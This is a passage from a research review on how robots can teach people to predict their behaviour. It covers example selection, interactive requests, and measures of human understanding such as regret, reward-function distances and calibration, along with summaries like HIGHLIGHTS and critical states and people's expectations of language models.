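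The robot's choice of which of the four beliefs to aim at had no significant effect overall on the number of rounds (p = 0.74) or the team's knowledge (p = 0.16). However, teams of three novices learned more when the robot aimed at an individual's belief, while teams of three proficient learners did better when it aimed at the team's belief. Jayaraman and colleagues therefore recommend estimating people's ability during the lesson and adapting to it.

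These results show how the method behaves when its assumptions hold. The simulated learners update their beliefs much as the teacher's model of them does, and never talk to each other. In a real team, the person who got the test right might explain the answer to the others, which could be quicker than anything the robot can do.

### Letting people ask

A robot can test people to find out what they don't know, but sometimes they already have a good idea of what that is. Qian and Unhelkar (2022), in *Evaluating the Role of Interactivity on Improving Transparency in Autonomous Agents*, let people set up a situation on the screen and ask what the robot would do in it.

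The 24 participants learned about three simulated robots. A rescue robot had to deal with a fire, debris and a patient in a fixed order. A navigation robot headed for the nearest odd-numbered door. A recycling robot picked items off a conveyor belt. For each robot, people could see up to 25 examples, each showing one action in one situation. They learned about one robot from examples that the teacher chose, about another from examples they requested, and about the remaining one from a mixture, deciding for themselves how many of each kind to see. They then answered 20 questions about what the robot would do and ranked its objectives.

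The mixture led to higher scores than the teacher's examples for all three robots. The largest gap was for the recycling robot, at 90% against 68%, but each of those figures comes from only eight people. Across the whole study, the teaching method had no significant effect on how well people predicted the robots (p = 0.17) or understood their objectives (p = 0.22). Its only significant effect was on how people rated the experience, and that result was barely significant (p = 0.049).

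The two conditions also differed in how the teacher chose examples. When people learned only from the teacher's examples, the teacher used Huang and colleagues' method. In the mixture, it used Qian and Unhelkar's method, which plans several examples ahead instead of picking the best one each time. Any advantage of the mixture could therefore come from better examples rather than from the chance to ask.

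Lee and colleagues cite this study as finding that a mixture gives the best results, both in tests and in people's opinions. That is too strong, since Qian and Unhelkar describe the mixture as comparable to letting people request every example. Comparable results would be more interesting if they held up in a larger study, because they would mean that people can choose their own examples about as well as an algorithm with a model of their beliefs. People do at least seem to value being able to choose. In the final survey, 92% rated the examples they had requested as important to their learning, compared with 63% for the quizzes, which came without feedback. One participant explained that requests had "allowed me to test my hypothesis of what was going on".

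People won't ask for examples to correct mistakes they don't suspect. Someone who has seen the delivery robot avoid mud once and is sure that it always does has no reason to ask about longer detours. Nor will they ask about the charger if they haven't noticed it. A test can expose these mistakes, but requests deal with doubts that a robot might never guess, so it makes sense for a robot to offer both. A robot can also use a request to infer what the person already knows. Someone who asks what it does about a three-step detour probably knows that it avoids mud and wants to know how long a detour it will take to do so.

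People can also teach the robot. Gu, Croft and Kulić (2024), in *Demonstration Based Explainable AI for Learning from Demonstration Methods*, studied people who were teaching a robot to navigate. The robot showed them a selection of the routes it had learnt, including failures and successes, and adapted the selection to their teaching. In a study with 26 people, this feedback improved the robot's performance, how efficiently people taught it and how well they understood it. Teaching gave these users a reason to look for the robot's mistakes, but a passenger has less reason to look for their own mistakes.

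### How much testing will people put up with?

In the full loop, after a second wrong answer, the robot keeps setting tests until the person gets one right, with no upper limit. Lee and colleagues excluded one participant whose number of demonstrations and tests was more than three standard deviations above the average, and suggest that the participant wasn't paying attention. They may be right, but someone who paid attention and didn't understand would also have been given test after test. After two or three failures, it would probably be better to go back to an easier demonstration, or to tell the person how many steps a mud square is worth.

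A robot could also save time by asking for a prediction just before a demonstration it was going to give anyway. The demonstration would then serve as the feedback, and the person would only have to draw one extra route. The robot could skip the question when the answer wouldn't change what it showed next, or when the likely mistakes have too little regret to matter much.

How much testing is reasonable depends on who is learning. An engineer who has to certify a delivery robot can be expected to answer 22 questions about it and might want more, while a passenger who has just got into a self-driving taxi might answer only one.

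## How should a person's understanding be measured?

A robot that tests people needs a way to score their answers, and whether a lesson seems to have worked can depend on which score it uses. In 2024, Lee and colleagues compared three ways of teaching and found a significant difference in regret, but not in how often people drew exactly the right route.

Researchers can read a simulated learner's weights and beliefs directly, but they can only infer a person's understanding from what the person does and says.

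| Measure | Simulated learner | Person |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between weights | compare its weights with w* | only if the person can state some weights |
| Probability of w* | read it off | not available |
| Remaining area of belief | calculate it | not available |
| Agreement with the policy | check every state | ask about a few states |
| Choice among trajectories | the option it scores highest | the option they pick |
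| Drawing the robot's route | the route it plans | the route they draw |
| Regret | score its route with w* | score their route with w* |
| Confidence | the probability it gives its prediction | the rating they give |
| Self-rated understanding | none | the rating they give |

A teacher can also model a person's beliefs, as Lee's particle filter does, and calculate the first three measures from the model. These measures describe the model, so they are only as accurate as its estimate of the person's beliefs.

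### Two learners who are both slightly wrong

Suppose the delivery robot's true penalty for a mud square, m, is 3 steps. Learner A believes it is 2.6, learner B believes it is 3.9, and both plan without errors. If avoiding one mud square takes two or four extra steps, both learners predict the robot correctly, because both their estimates lie between 2 and 4. If the detour avoids three mud squares, their predictions can differ.

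| Extra steps to go round | What the robot does | A's prediction | B's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | goes round (8 against 9) | drives through (7.8 against 8), regret 1 | goes round (11.7 against 8) |
| 10 | drives through (9 against 10) | drives through (7.8 against 10) | goes round (11.7 against 10), regret 1 |

A's belief about the weights is closer to the truth than B's, with an error of 0.4 instead of 0.9. But B would do better on a test that used only the eight-step detour, and the two would have the same accuracy and the same regret on a test that used both maps. Who predicts better therefore depends on the choice of test maps, even when one person's weights are closer to the truth.

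A does better than B on a larger set of maps. If we count every combination of one to six mud squares with an even number of extra steps, A gets three maps wrong, with a total regret of 4, and B gets six wrong, with a total regret of 13. But this set is also a choice, because it treats every combination as equally important. B would be the better predictor in a town full of three-square patches with eight-step detours.

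Closeness does limit how bad a mistake can be. Someone who predicts the trajectory ξ̂ thinks that it scores at least as well as the robot's trajectory ξ* under the weights they believe in, ŵ. It follows that

regret ≤ (w* − ŵ)·(φ(ξ*) − φ(ξ̂))

So for the delivery robot, the regret can't exceed the error in m multiplied by the number of mud squares at stake. With three squares, the limit is 1.2 for A and 2.7 for B. With a hundred, it is 40 for A and 90 for B.

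### Distance between weights

Wilde and Alonso-Mora (2023), in *Do we use the Right Measure?*, found the same problem in research on robots that learn from people, where the robot estimates a simulated user's true weights. Many researchers score the estimate by the cosine of the angle between the true and estimated weight vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way, or by the mean squared error.

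In one example, a robot trades off the length of its path against jerkiness, and the user gives both a weight of 0.5. Two estimates of these weights, (0.4, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.4), both have a cosine similarity of 0.98 and a squared error of 0.01, so these measures rate them equally. But on one map, the first estimate has a regret of 0.08 and the second 0.52. On another map with a different destination, the first has a regret of 0.17 and the second has none.

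Wilde and Alonso-Mora also prove that, unless the weights match exactly, the lost reward has no upper limit, however close the cosine is to 1. The inequality above suggests why, since a small error in a weight can cause any amount of lost reward if there is enough mud.

To see how often this matters, they drew 100 random sets of weights for each of three simulated tasks: navigating, driving and serving drinks. They treated some sets as the user's true weights and all 100 as possible estimates. They correlated the cosine with the share of the best possible reward that each estimate earned, within each combination of user and environment. The average correlations were 0.41, 0.45 and 0.45. Some of the relationships were almost linear, and others were slightly negative.

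The mathematics also applies to people who learn about robots, with the person's belief in place of the robot's estimate. The correlations may not hold for people, because the estimates were random and many were far from the true weights, w*. People who have just had a lesson might all be fairly close to w*, and nobody knows how well their distance from it would predict their errors. A person's belief is also harder to measure in practice, because a researcher can read a robot's estimate from its memory but would have to ask a person what they believe.

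Different measures of distance can also rank learners differently. If a third learner believed that m was 2.2, their error in m would be 0.8, slightly smaller than B's. But on the circle of weights for mud and steps, they would be 6.0 degrees from the truth, farther than B, who is 4.1 degrees away.

### Comparing whole reward functions

Two reward functions can lead to the same behaviour even if one isn't a multiple of the other. Suppose one person thinks the delivery robot loses a point for every step. Another thinks it also gains a point for each step towards its destination and loses one for each step away from it. The extra rule adds the same total to every route between the same two places, so both people predict the same behaviour, but their weights would still differ if compared.

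The extra rule is an example of potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the reward, where Φ can be any function of the state. (Here, γ is 1 and Φ is minus the distance to the destination.) Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, designed a distance called EPIC that ignores such changes. It converts each reward function into a standard form without shaping, then calculates the correlation ρ between the two sets of rewards. The distance is

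√((1 − ρ)/2)

which is 0 if the rewards are equivalent and 1 if they are exact opposites. Gleave and colleagues proved that a small EPIC distance limits the regret of an optimal policy. They also found that the distance between a learned reward and the true one predicted how well a policy trained on the learned reward would do, even in new environments.

EPIC also ignores a constant added to every reward. Ignoring it is harmless in a task that never ends, but an extra half point per step would make the delivery robot treat a mud square as being as bad as six steps instead of three. To detect this, the comparison has to include the time after the robot arrives, when it earns nothing.

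Several successors to EPIC exist. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, proposed DARD, which takes into account how the robot's actions change its surroundings. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, went further and designed a family of distances with limits in both directions. If the distance between two reward functions R₁ and R₂ is d, and R₂ ranks policy π₂ at least as high as π₁, then

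J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U × (range of J₁) × d

J₁ is the expected total reward under R₁, its range is the difference in J₁ between the best and worst policies, and U is a constant. The left side is the loss from switching to a policy because it scores better under R₂. A small distance therefore guarantees a small loss. Skalse and colleagues also prove that a large distance guarantees that some such switch would cause a large loss.

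In a test on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments, the correlation between these distances and regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for a comparable STARC distance. Changing how EPIC scales the rewards and measures the gap between them reduced its correlation to 0.052.

Skalse and colleagues argue that nobody should expect to improve much on STARC, because any distance with both guarantees must agree with it up to constant factors. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) repeats this result. But two distances that agree up to constant factors can still rank a pair of learners differently, and no single distance can show that B beats A on one map and loses on another.

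These distances are useful for simulated learners, whose reward functions researchers can inspect. To apply them to a person, a researcher would need to know how the person thinks the robot scores every possible step.

### Certainty inside the model

Huang and colleagues chose examples to raise the learner's belief in w*, so in simulations they measured success by the probability the learner gave to w*. This measure doesn't account for how far the other weights the learner considers likely are from w*. Suppose the true value of m is 3. A learner evenly torn between 3 and 2.9 gives the true value a probability of 0.5, and so does one evenly torn between 3 and 12, but the first will almost always predict the robot correctly, while the second will often expect absurd detours.

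The probability also depends on the list of candidates. If the list contains 50 values between 2.9 and 3.1, even an excellent learner might give the true value only a 2% chance.

The remaining area of belief doesn't have this problem, but it measures how precise a belief is, not whether it is correct. This makes no difference for an exact learner, because the remaining area always contains w*. But a person can be certain and wrong. For example, someone wrongly convinced that m is 12 has no remaining uncertainty about mud.

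A small area doesn't guarantee good predictions, even from an exact learner. Brown and Niekum point out that a teacher who stops at a given area would therefore have to tune that threshold for every environment. They instead define success by policy loss, w*·(μ* − μ̂), where μ* and μ̂ are the expected feature totals of the robot's policy and the learner's. This is regret, averaged over the places where the robot might start.

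### Asking people about the features

Researchers can learn something about the weights people think a robot gives to different features by asking them. Sanneman and Shah proposed four tests of reward understanding in *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, and two of them ask people directly. In one, people describe in their own words which features affect the robot's reward and how much. In the other, they pick those features from a list that also includes some that aren't part of the reward, and give a weight to each one they pick.

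Both tests use the same scoring formula. The researcher lists the features the person named, along with every pairwise comparison of their importance, and makes the same kind of list for the robot. The score is the number of items on both lists divided by the total number of items on either list, counting shared items once.

For the delivery robot, the list has six items: mud, steps, recharging, and the three comparisons between them. Someone who names only mud and steps, and says that mud matters more, has three correct items and scores 3/6, or 0.5. If they also think that letterboxes matter slightly, they add three wrong items and score 3/9, or 0.33.

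Unlike a test without chargers, the formula would identify someone who has never noticed the charger. But it depends only on the order of the weights, so A and B would get the same score, as would anyone else who thinks a mud square is worse than a step, no matter how much worse.

In the other two tests, people choose the best of several trajectories or demonstrate the best one. Sanneman later tested four measures on people, and a factor analysis separated feature alignment from policy alignment. This result supports reporting two scores instead of adding everything into one total, as the 2021 proposal also suggested doing. It doesn't show that either score predicts how well someone will anticipate a robot in daily life.

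### Predicting actions and routes

The most direct way to measure how well a person understands a robot is to ask them to predict what it will do. Researchers can ask about a single action, have people choose among several trajectories, or have them draw the whole route.

Questions about single actions are quick, and they measure agreement with the policy. But someone with high agreement can still predict routes poorly. If they have a 90% chance of getting each step right, and their errors are independent, they will predict a ten-step route correctly only 35% of the time. The measure also counts every state equally, including ones the robot rarely visits.

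When people choose among trajectories, their score depends on the alternatives, since anyone can rule out absurd ones but near misses are hard even for someone who understands the robot well. The 2021 proposal is to ask the questions that reveal the most about a person's beliefs. These tend to have options that are hard to tell apart, so the percentage of correct answers would probably understate how well people predict the robot in ordinary situations.

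Guessing also has to be taken into account. One common correction is

(score − chance) / (1 − chance)

which gives 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect score. In Lage and colleagues' study, it turns the best group averages, 45% in the HIV task and 38% in the gridworld, into 0.27 and 0.23.

Hardly anyone could draw a correct route by luck, but a person can do well with a simple rule. Someone who has learned nothing about mud and always draws the shortest route will be right whenever the robot drives through the mud. Researchers should therefore compare participants with simple strategies like this one, as well as with random guessing. If the robot goes round the mud on half the maps, a person who always draws the shortest route, or always goes round, will get at most half of them right.

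Skalse and colleagues object to evaluating a learned reward function by finding the best policy for it, because when that policy does badly, it is hard to tell whether the reward function or the planning was at fault. Similarly, a person who draws the robot's behaviour incorrectly may have misunderstood its trade-offs or made a mistake in planning, so it would help to ask people to state the trade-offs as well.

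Researchers could also infer a person's weights from the routes they draw, then compute what someone with those weights would expect on thousands of other maps. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) used a similar measure for a robot arm that learned from people. The researchers fitted a reward function to each participant's demonstrations, then measured the true reward of the trajectories that function selected.

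The risk is that every other kind of mistake a person makes will also affect the fitted weights. Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026), in *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, show that standard methods can mistake people's false beliefs about how the world works for preferences. If someone thinks the delivery robot would get stuck in deep mud, they will draw a detour every time. Judging by the fitted weights, they would then appear to greatly overestimate m, even though they may never have thought about how the robot weighs mud against steps.

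### How much does an error matter?

To average regret over different maps, researchers often scale it first. The 2021 proposal scores a drawn route as

1 − (R(ξ*) − R(ξ̂)) / R(ξ*)

where R is the robot's total reward for a trajectory. A correct route scores 1, and a worse one is supposed to score less. But on the delivery robot's short-detour map, the correct route is worth −6 and the wrong one −7, so the wrong one scores 1.17. Wilde and Alonso-Mora note that such ratios have to be inverted when rewards are negative, which gives 0.86, and need some other adjustment when rewards can have either sign.

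Inverting the ratio doesn't solve the whole problem. If the robot also earned 26 points for completing the delivery, the two routes would be worth 20 and 19, and the wrong one would score 0.95. The person's mistake would look smaller, even though the mistake and its regret are the same. It would be better to divide the regret by the gap between the best and worst routes in the question, because a fixed bonus on every route doesn't change that gap.

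Regret is still about what the robot loses. To measure what an error costs the person, researchers would need to decide how bad each kind of mistake is for them:

expected cost = Σ P(e) × c(ξ̂, ξ*)

where P(e) is how often the person will meet environment e, and c is the cost to them of expecting ξ̂ when the robot follows ξ*.

A and B each make one error with a regret of 1, but the consequences may be very different. A wrongly expects the robot to drive through the mud, and might stand on the dry path just as the robot comes along it. B wrongly expects it to take the dry path, and might wait there for a parcel that has gone the other way. If a collision is ten times as bad as a missed parcel, B is better prepared for these two maps, even though A's weights are closer to w*.

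How serious a wrong prediction is depends partly on judgement and differs between users. If researchers report which errors people made, readers can decide for themselves how serious each one was.

### Choosing the test environments

Good performance on one map is weak evidence of good performance on another. Wilde and Alonso-Mora measured how well the same estimated weights did in a training environment and in others, and found average correlations of 0.44 for navigation, 0.48 for driving and 0.80 for serving drinks. This is a reason to test people on several new maps, even if they did perfectly on the ones in the lesson.

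A test that uses randomly chosen environments may be too easy. In two of the driving environments that Wilde and Alonso-Mora plotted, almost any weights produced nearly optimal driving for four of the five simulated users. Questions about such environments can't show whether someone understands the robot. A random test on Huang and colleagues' simulated motorway would have consisted mostly of these questions, because most environments there didn't involve the other car.

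The choice of maps should depend on what the test is for. To estimate how often people will be wrong in practice, researchers need maps in the same proportions as people will encounter them. To compare two lessons, they need maps on which the lessons might lead people to make different predictions.

Researchers can measure both a person's errors on close calls and their overall error rate by testing close calls more often than they occur, then weighting the results by how common each kind of trip is. Suppose 5% of the robot's trips involve a close call, and a person predicts 40% of those wrongly but only 1% of the rest. The overall error rate is 0.05 × 40% + 0.95 × 1%, or about 3%. A test with only close calls would give an error rate of 40%, and the person would seem to understand the robot much less well.

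Lage and colleagues' study illustrates how much the choice of test questions can matter. For each task, they chose nine questions for which each action was correct about equally often, so nobody could do well by always giving the same answer. In the gridworld, they also left out states with more than one optimal action. They wanted the questions to preserve the pattern from their simulations, in which each learner did better with examples chosen for it.

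The test questions preserved the pattern, but in the HIV task they exaggerated it. Across all unseen states, the imitation learner did 13 percentage points better with its own examples than with the reward learner's. On the nine test questions, it got six right with its own examples and three with the reward learner's, a gap of 33 points. Such a test is good for detecting a difference between sets of examples, but it gives a poor estimate of the size of that difference.

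A short test can establish a lot if the questions are well chosen. Brown and colleagues study efficient ways to check that a robot's values match a person's, and the same idea applies when a robot tests a person. Someone who correctly predicts what the delivery robot does about three mud squares, with both an eight-step and a ten-step detour, must believe that m is between 2.67 and 3.33. If they also plan without errors, they will be right about every map with up to four mud squares at stake, and could first make a mistake with five squares and a 14-step detour.

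Two questions are enough only if the person isn't guessing. Someone who chose between the two routes at random would pass one time in four. Two more questions of the same kind would reduce this to one in 16, and would also catch people who had miscounted.

For a robot that could hurt someone, the worst-case error may matter more than the average. Wilde and Alonso-Mora suggest choosing test environments adversarially, by searching for those where the error is greatest. The largest error found could then be a limit on the error elsewhere. Among the maps with up to six mud squares, the largest regret is 2 for A and 4 for B. Finding such maps for a person is harder because the search has to rely on a model of what the person believes.

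### Confidence and self-ratings

Researchers should also measure whether people's confidence in their predictions is justified, because a passenger who knows they are unsure what a self-driving car will do can be ready to brake. Well-calibrated people are right about 80% of the time when they say they are 80% sure.

The confidence score in Huang and colleagues' study penalises confident errors, but it doesn't reward good calibration. If someone has a probability p of being right and reports a confidence of c, their average score is c(2p − 1). This is highest at the maximum confidence of 7 whenever p is above one half, so a person who is 55% sure would score best by claiming to be certain.

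The Brier score, which comes from weather forecasting, doesn't have this flaw. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. If two people each get seven out of ten predictions right, the one who always said 90% scores 0.25 and the one who always said 70% scores 0.21. Huang and colleagues' measure would have given the more confident person the better score.

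Calibration takes many questions to measure. A perfectly calibrated person who is 80% sure of each of ten predictions will get six or fewer right about 12% of the time. With the six to nine questions typical of these studies, researchers can estimate calibration for a group but hardly for an individual.

General ratings of understanding are easier to collect, but they didn't track regret in Lee and colleagues' 2024 study. A carefully designed questionnaire may do better than a single question about how well someone understands. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Evaluating the Objective and Subjective Impacts of xAI* (2022) introduced a questionnaire on how explainable people find an artificial agent, and its scores correlated with measures of how well people worked with the agent.

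People can value an explanation that they don't need. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) studied whether a score for how well a reward function matches someone's preferences helps practitioners to judge reward functions. Of the participants, 91% said that this information improved their understanding and reduced mental demand. But three participants made no mistakes with the reward function alone, and took less time than when they had the score and a visualisation. Ratings are the right way to find out whether people like a lesson, but a study that claims people can predict the robot needs to test their predictions.

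### Testing again later

Most of these studies test people right after the lesson, but a passenger in a self-driving car may not encounter another difficult merge for weeks. Narayan's thesis on erroneous examples included a second test a day or so later, but that test was too small to show which lessons last.

A delayed test needs new maps that are as difficult as the first ones. If people see the same maps again, they may remember their earlier answers. If the new maps are easier, people may seem to have improved when they have forgotten something. Researchers can prepare two sets of maps and give half the participants one set first and the other half the other set first.

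Taking the immediate test can itself change what people remember, which is known as the testing effect. To measure how much people remember from the lesson alone, researchers could randomly assign some participants to take only the delayed test. They also need to follow up with people who don't come back, or at least compare those people's first scores with everyone else's. If the people who found the robot confusing are the most likely to drop out, the average score will rise even if nobody has learned more.

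The delayed test could also include a few maps from the lesson. Someone who predicts the robot correctly on those maps but not on new ones has probably forgotten the rule and remembers only the pictures.

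## How should examples be chosen when there is no simple reward to recover?

Scoring a person's predictions by regret requires the robot to maximise a reward defined by a set of weights, w*. Reward-based teaching depends on this too, and also assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of a few features and that the person knows what those features are.

The delivery robot meets all three conditions because researchers designed it to. A robot controlled by a neural network may meet none of them. Engineers usually write a reward function to train the network, but training produces a policy, which can make mistakes that a robot maximizing that reward would not make. If the network works directly from camera images, there may also be no short list of features that describes what it responds to.

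### When the person's account leaves something out

Suppose someone knows that the delivery robot loses points for steps and mud, but thinks its charger is an ordinary square. On one map, the direct route takes four steps and crosses one mud square. The only route around the mud takes ten steps and passes the charger. The robot takes the longer route because it scores −10 + 3.5 = −6.5, while the direct route scores −7.

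The person sees a robot take six extra steps to avoid one mud square, finds nothing odd about the example, and concludes that m, its penalty for mud, is at least 6. They would then predict a detour on the long-detour map, where there is no charger, but the robot would drive through the mud. That choice implies that m is at most 4, so for an exact learner with the same two features, no value of m fits both choices. A person might decide that the robot is erratic, or treat its second choice as a slip and keep believing that m is at least 6.

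The teacher could clear this up by showing the first map again without the charger, so that the robot drives straight through. But the teacher would first have to infer that the person hadn't noticed the charger.

A robot that isn't optimal can cause the same misunderstanding. If a badly trained robot takes the ten-step route on a map with no charger, anyone who assumes it acts optimally will again conclude that m is at least 6. Even someone who knows w* exactly would wrongly predict the direct route, yet their regret would be zero, because regret compares their prediction with the best route, not the robot's route. To predict such a robot, people have to learn where it fails.

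The weighted sum can also be a problem. Suppose mud clogs the robot's wheels after three squares, and each further square of mud carries twice the penalty. A weighted sum can represent this with an extra feature for crossing mud with clogged wheels, but someone who has only seen the robot cross single muddy squares has no reason to think of that feature.

### Picking the moments with the most at stake

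Lage and colleagues divide methods for choosing examples into two kinds. Some use a model of how people generalise, as Huang and colleagues' 2017 driving study did. Others use a rule of thumb about which situations are important or varied. A rule of thumb doesn't require a list of features, a set of weights or a theory of how people learn.

The best-known rule comes from Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, who compare their summaries to the videos that sports scouts make of a player's best moments, though theirs are meant to include failures too. The rule uses the robot's Q-values. Q(s, a) is the total reward the robot expects if it takes action a in state s and then carries on as usual. The importance of a state is

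I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

where the maximum and minimum are over the available actions. A state is important if the wrong action there would cost the robot a lot.

As the robot runs in simulation, the algorithm keeps the most important states found so far, replacing the least important whenever it finds a more important one. It saves each state as part of a short clip, so that people can see what led up to it and what happened next. In Amir and Amir's experiments, the algorithm went through 50 simulated games and kept five clips of 40 states each, with a gap between clips so that they didn't overlap.

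The most important states may all look alike, so Amir and Amir also tried a version called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. It compares each new state with the most similar one already in the summary, and replaces the old state if the new one is more important. A less important state can therefore stay in the summary if nothing else resembles it.

For the delivery robot, choosing by importance selects very different examples from the ones that reveal its weights. The table treats each route as a single action and adds a map with a swamp, where the direct route takes 12 steps and crosses ten mud squares.

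| Map | Through the mud | Round the mud | Importance | What an exact learner concludes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short detour | −7 | −6 | 1 | m is at least 2 |
| Long detour | −7 | −8 | 1 | m is at most 4 |
| Swamp | −42 | −14 | 28 | m is at least 0.2 |

HIGHLIGHTS would choose the swamp, which gives almost no information about m because nearly any robot that dislikes mud would go round it. Close decisions narrow down the weights, but they have low importance by definition because little depends on them. The swamp is still a good example for someone who wants to know whether the robot is competent, because a badly trained one might drive in.

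### Choosing a Pac-Man player

Amir and Amir also tested how well people judge competence. They trained three programs on Ms. Pac-Man, an arcade game about eating pellets and avoiding ghosts, for 200, 400 and 2,000 games. The programs averaged 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points. Participants watched summaries of two programs side by side, without seeing the scores, and chose which one should play on their behalf. They earned a bonus each time they picked the better player.

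In the first experiment, 40 people saw summaries made by HIGHLIGHTS, summaries of random clips, and summaries of the first clips from the program's play. They chose the better player more often with HIGHLIGHTS than with either alternative. The odds of a correct choice were 2.38 times as high as with random clips, which would raise a success rate of 60% to 78%. The paper reports p = 0.001 for this difference, but its test statistic corresponds to about 0.008. Most of the advantage over random clips came from one pair of programs, the 400-game and 2,000-game players. The first clips were especially misleading about the best player, perhaps because it took more risks early on.

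In a second experiment with 48 people, the advantage over random clips was clearer. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV also did better than the basic version, but only for the two weakest players, which were the hardest to tell apart.

Participants often explained that choice by saying that the HIGHLIGHTS-DIV summary showed the weakest player being eaten by a ghost. They correctly identified the worse player, but one death in five clips is weak evidence, because a summary of a better player could easily have included one too. Amir and Amir recognise that people may give single events too much or too little weight, and suggest that summaries convey how likely each situation is.

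Nobody in these experiments had to predict what a program would do next. Amir and Amir mention prediction only as something future studies could measure. A person could choose the better player every time without knowing which way it would turn at the next corner.

### Critical states

Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, came closer to testing prediction. They wanted people to know when to take control from a robot, and proposed showing them its critical states, in which it matters a great deal which action the robot takes. They give two rules for finding these. A state is critical if

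- the entropy of the robot's choice of action is below a threshold, or
- max Q(s, a) − average Q(s, a) is above a threshold.

Entropy measures how random a choice is. With four possible actions, it is 2 bits if the robot is equally likely to take any of them, and 0 if it always takes the same one. Under ordinary training, a robot may act predictably in every state, so every state would look critical. Huang and colleagues therefore used a training method that also rewards randomness, which teaches the robot to act predictably only where its choice matters.

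The second rule is like the one in HIGHLIGHTS, but it compares the best action's value with the average instead of the worst. Suppose the four actions are worth 10, 10, 10 and 0 in one state, and 10, 0, 0 and 0 in another. HIGHLIGHTS gives both states an importance of 10. This rule gives them 2.5 and 7.5, because a random action would usually be fine in the first state but bad in the second. Huang and colleagues found this rule more reliable in practice than the one based on entropy.

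Their first study had 72 participants and used the video game Pong. The researchers built the sets of critical states by hand so that each contained at most one error. In one set, the paddle moved the wrong way. Another left out a state in which the paddle had to move at once, as if the program didn't classify that state as critical. A comparison group learned only that the program won 95% of its games.

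People who saw a wrong action trusted the program much less than those who saw a correct set of examples (p < 0.0001). People who saw a set with a missing state gave about the same ratings as those who saw the correct set, though they were slightly more inclined to take control. A wrong action is easier to notice than a missing state. Almost half of the people who saw only correct actions still said they would take control in a situation like one the program had just handled well.

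In the second study, 60 people judged two neural networks that steered a car on a simulated motorway. One had trained for 10,000 rounds and the other for 3,000. Their crash rates were similar, at one per 700 and one per 640 time steps, but the less-trained one failed in a few simple situations that the other could handle. To choose critical states without near-duplicates, the researchers sorted the most critical 10% of states into ten clusters and picked one from each. One group saw these ten states for each network, another saw each network drive for a minute, and the rest saw how each acted in random states. Everyone then rated how likely they would be to take control in nine new situations, seven of them critical.

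Of the three groups, only the one that saw critical states was significantly more inclined to take control from the worse driver than from the better one (p = 0.001). Trust ratings for the two drivers followed the same pattern, but not significantly.

This is good evidence that critical states helped people tell these two drivers apart, but weaker evidence that people could predict either of them. The main test combines all seven critical situations, and the paper identifies only two that the worse driver gets wrong and the better one handles. People who distrusted the worse driver everywhere would produce the same result as people who knew where it would fail.

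The group that saw critical states was also less inclined than the other groups to take control overall, even from the worse driver. Huang and colleagues count this as a benefit, because people who trust a robot interfere less. But where the worse driver would have failed, a passenger who had seen randomly chosen examples of driving might have been safer.

### What a highlight reel leaves out

A summary of critical moments doesn't show people how the robot behaves the rest of the time. Someone who has watched five near-collisions may expect a nervous ride, even though the car spends most of its time cruising in one lane. If the car handles emergencies well but drifts about on an empty road, they may instead expect a steadier ride than they would get. Including clips of ordinary situations would help, although some of them would be dull.

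What counts as important depends on the robot's own values, and this problem is harder to fix. Suppose the delivery robot drives across flower beds, and its reward function doesn't include flowers. It gets no less reward for crossing a flower bed than for crossing a pavement, so its Q-values don't reflect the difference, and neither rule would pick out the moment when it crushes the flowers. The owner would probably consider that moment the most important part of the demonstration.

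Amir and Amir raise a related problem with poorly trained programs, which may not identify the states that people would consider important. Their warnings may therefore be the least useful, even though these are the programs people most need to be warned about.

Summaries can also make different robots look alike. *I Don't Think So* (2021) points out that two programs are likely to rate the same states as important. If they also act similarly in those states, their HIGHLIGHTS summaries may look much the same even when one program is far better overall. For a person choosing between two robots, it makes more sense to show where they would act differently, as Amir and Amir had also suggested.

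In Amir and Amir's second experiment, participants made more mistakes with random clips than with HIGHLIGHTS but were about as confident. Amir and Amir suggest that people may think a short summary is enough because they don't know what is missing.

Researchers have since proposed many other ways to choose examples. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a study of whether people can judge a program's ability from one type of highlight or need a mixture. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists HIGHLIGHTS alongside methods that show the milestones a program tries to reach, or the states that most influenced its training.

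People may look for a goal even when nobody is trying to teach them one, as they did in *Can you see how I learn?* (2025). They can still reason about rewards when the method for choosing examples doesn't use them, and a highlight reel could easily suggest the wrong goal.

### Predicting a language model from its answers

Large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots, are an extreme case of a system with no simple reward to recover. People still have to decide when to rely on them, often after seeing only a few answers.

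Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people generalise from one answer to another. Participants first estimated how likely an unnamed LLM was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how it had answered a different question, and could revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in standard LLM tests, on subjects from law to arithmetic. The researchers collected 18,972 before-and-after estimates.

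For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. The researchers therefore trained a program to find pairs that would, and used it to choose most of the later questions. On new pairs, the best version scored 0.81 at predicting which would change people's estimates, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A version that considered only whether the first answer was right scored 0.60. So people generalise in fairly regular ways that depend on what the questions are about. They also tend to react more to a wrong answer than to a right one.

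People's predictions can follow a regular pattern and still be wrong. In one pair of puzzles, an LLM correctly worked out who was playing which position after some footballers swapped places. People who saw this became more confident that an LLM would solve the second, almost identical puzzle, but the LLM Llama-2 got it wrong.

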